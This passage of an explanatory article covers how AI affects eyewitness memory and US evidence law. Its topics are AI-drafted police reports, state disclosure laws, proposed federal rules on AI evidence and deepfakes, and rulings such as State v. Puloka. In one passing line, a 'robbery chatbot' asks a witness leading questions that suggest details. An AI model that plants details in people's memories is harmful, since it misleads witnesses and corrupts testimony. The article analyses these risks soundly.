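The researchers want courtroom presentation tools and body-camera systems to detect AI-altered media and keep it out of evidence. This would not have helped Titus, because even a perfect detector would have found nothing to exclude at his trial. Nor would it help if a witness had seen a fake picture at home and neither side offered that picture as evidence.

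### Recording what a witness remembers first

A record of the victim's initial doubt might have saved Titus if it had been taken seriously. Lineup researchers recommend that police make such a record by immediately asking witnesses how confident they are.

In 2021, John Wixted, Gary Wells, Brandon Garrett and Loftus argued that police should test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. They had previously been on opposite sides of the debate about how far to trust a confident first identification. They reasoned that a lineup makes the suspect's face familiar, so a witness who later sees the suspect in another lineup or in court may recognise the face from the first lineup instead of from the crime.

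A picture on social media can have the same effect before any lineup, so officers should also ask what the witness has already seen. The advice to test a witness only once applies to recognising a suspect. Witnesses can describe an event more than once, provided nobody suggests details to them.

Good interviewers therefore start with open questions, such as "What happened next?", which don't suggest details to the witness. The robbery chatbot asked questions that did. In 1999 the US Department of Justice published a guide that told officers to avoid leading questions and to encourage witnesses to stay away from media accounts of the incident. An updated version could add chatbots to the sources witnesses are encouraged to avoid.

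An early account is less certain to protect the memory itself. Fiona Gabbert, Lorraine Hope and Ronald Fisher developed a booklet in which witnesses write down what they saw soon afterwards, and found that it made people more resistant to misleading information. But in 2009 Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich found that recalling an event soon after seeing it can make people more suggestible, perhaps because they pay closer attention when the same details come up again. Either way, the record preserves what the witness said before anyone misled them.

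Such a record may also become more useful in US federal courts. Under the long-standing rule, if a witness contradicts something they told the police earlier, the jury can generally use the earlier statement only to judge whether the witness is believable. An amendment to Rule 801(d)(1)(A) would make any testifying witness's prior inconsistent statements admissible as evidence of what happened, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules. If a witness first told police that the robbers came on foot and later testified about a car, the jury could then treat the first statement as evidence that they came on foot. The amendment was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, subject to final approvals.

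### Police reports drafted by AI

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells Draft One, a program that drafts a police report from a camera's audio. The officer then edits and signs the report. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that use AI to draft reports. The Wayne County prosecutor there has urged caution. In 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refused to accept narratives that officers had written with AI.

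There is a good case for these programs. Officers forget things too, and often write reports at the end of a long shift. A recording preserves people's exact words, and later pictures or conversations can't change it.

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) provides some evidence that police reports improve when officers write them with an AI system's help. Experts compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted reports scored slightly higher on all six measures. Two of the differences were significant, including the one for terminology (4.20 against 3.97), though neither would remain significant after correcting for six comparisons. The measures included completeness and neutrality, but the paper does not mention checking the reports' facts against recordings.

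Claims about saving time are harder to assess. Axon says Draft One halves the time needed to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Officers who used the system in the comparison above estimated it saved 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual time. But *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of police video, cites a randomised trial in which drafting software did not change how long reports took to complete. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). A randomised trial is better evidence than users' estimates, though newer software may be faster.

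In the best-known error, from Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* from a television in the background, and the software produced a report in which the officer turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) argues that this is the safest kind of mistake, because nobody will believe it. It would be much easier to miss the error in a report that a suspect reached *into* his waistband when he had only reached *toward* it. A program that works from audio can't detect the gesture, so it would have to rely on what somebody said, or guess.

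Reading a draft can make an officer's testimony better or worse, depending on how often the draft is wrong and how much the officer would have remembered without it. As a rough guide, about 84% of people in the road sign experiment were right after an accurate summary and 45% after a misleading one.

If officers without a draft would be right about such a detail 64% of the time, an accurate draft would raise that by 20 percentage points and a wrong one would lower it by 19. Drafts would then help on average if they were right about half the time or more. If officers would be right 80% of the time on their own, an accurate draft would raise that by only 4 points and a wrong one would lower it by 35. Drafts would then have to be right about 90% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy on average. On this reasoning, AI drafts are most useful for details that officers tend to forget, such as exact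 words, and most harmful for details they would have remembered.

Officers could get much of the benefit with less of the risk by recording their own account before opening the draft. In 2017, two civil rights organisations, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Upturn, similarly recommended that officers write an initial report before watching body-camera footage. Writing a full report first would use up any time the software saves, but a two-minute spoken account at the end of a call might be enough.

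### State laws on AI-drafted reports

California's governor signed SB 524, a law on police reports written with AI, on 10 October 2025. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require police to disclose that they used AI. But while the bill was still pending, the digital rights group EFF had already named Utah as a state passing laws on the technology.

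Under SB 524, a report must name each AI program that helped write it and state prominently that AI wrote it in full or in part. The officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. PolicyRisk's *California SB 524* adds that only the signed report, not an AI draft, counts as the officer's statement.

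Utah's law, passed in March 2025, is narrower. It requires a disclaimer on AI-written reports and requires authors to certify that they have checked the reports for accuracy, but it does not include California's rule on keeping drafts. Neither state requires officers to write their own account first.

California's rule on drafts matters because, as EFF complains, the software makes it hard to tell which parts of a finished report AI wrote. In 2025 an Axon product manager said that Draft One was designed not to store the original draft. A defence lawyer who obtains a stored draft can see what the officer changed.

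A police report drafted by software doesn't show what the officer remembered before reading it. If the draft includes a shouted threat and the officer leaves it in, the officer may remember the threat or may have trusted the software. The officer's signature may also reflect that trust, unless the officer checks the draft against the recording instead of relying on memory.

### Proposed federal rules on AI evidence

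In federal courts, an expert witness who relies on AI must satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods. The standard is less clear when someone presents an AI system's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May that it had proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to such output, and had published it for comment in August 2025.

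The comments were mixed, and on 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed for now. It had already rewritten the rule so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, and would have to notify the other side in advance. Adopting this version would require another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

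The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, 901(c), which it is holding in reserve. Normally, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an exhibit is genuine. Under the draft, if the other side presented enough evidence that AI had fabricated the exhibit, the party offering it would have to show that it was more likely genuine than not.

The committee saw no immediate need for this rule, partly because only 15 judges in a survey had dealt with deepfake issues. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) gives the number surveyed as 931. Fakes that nobody had noticed could not appear in the survey results.

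Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no rule squarely stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. In the abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he proposes extending the hearsay rule, which generally keeps witnesses from repeating what other people told them, to statements by AI. That would cover a witness who says "the chatbot told me there was a car", but not one who has come to remember the car and says "I saw it".

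### Court rulings on AI-made video

The leading US ruling on AI-enhanced video is *State v. Puloka*, a 2024 decision by a trial court in King County, Washington. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* describes the case in detail. The defendant was on trial for killing three people, and a bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The footage was blurry, so the defence hired a videographer to sharpen it with Topaz Video AI.

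A forensic analyst for the prosecution testified that the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, so it had generated most of what viewers would see, and that it had removed information from the original. The videographer did not know which videos the AI was trained on or whether it was generative.

The judge excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method and could not reproduce it. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes the judge's concern about "a muddling of eyewitness testimony". The jury saw the original video and other evidence and convicted the defendant, who received life without parole.

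Resch found no published US decision approving generative AI enhancement of trial video. Later rulings have dealt with other uses of AI. In September 2025 a California judge threw out a civil case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. IBTimes UK reports that an Arizona court overturned a sentence in a case involving an AI-generated video of the victim.

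### Why authenticating exhibits does not protect memories

These rules and rulings decide which exhibits a jury may see. Suppose a bystander watches a street fight and, a week later, sees a picture of it online that has been edited with AI to put a knife in one man's hand. Neither side offers the picture in court, so the judge has no exhibit to rule on, but the bystander testifies to having seen a knife at the fight.

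Witnesses generally need personal knowledge of what they describe, but someone who stood a few metres from the fight easily meets that low threshold. Cross-examination may not help much either, because it can expose a lie or a contradiction, but this witness is honest and may be confident. Unless someone asks about the picture, or recorded the bystander's account before they saw it, the lawyers may have no reason to suspect that the memory of the knife didn't come from the fight.

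A changed memory can help a fake picture become evidence. Courts often accept a photograph because a witness confirms that it shows the scene accurately. If the picture has already shaped what the witness remembers, the witness may sincerely confirm it. In its note on draft Rule 901(c), the committee warns of a similar problem, that a person with "knowledge" may believe a deepfake is genuine. That is one reason the draft would require stronger proof, but the requirement would apply only to the picture, not to the witness's testimony about the knife.

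In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that due process requires a judge to screen an eyewitness identification for reliability only if the police arranged the suggestive circumstances in which it was made. A misleading picture posted by a stranger would not trigger this requirement. The defence could still question the witness about the picture, call a memory expert where the court allows one, or ask for a jury instruction.

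Courts have dealt with altered memories before, when police hypnotised witnesses to help them remember. California responded with a law that allows such witnesses to testify in criminal cases only about what they recalled before the hypnosis, and only if someone had recorded it by then. A similar rule would be hard to apply to pictures online, because people rarely know exactly when they saw one. The rule would suit AI-drafted police reports better, because software can log when an officer first opened the draft. The officer would still need to have recorded an account before then.
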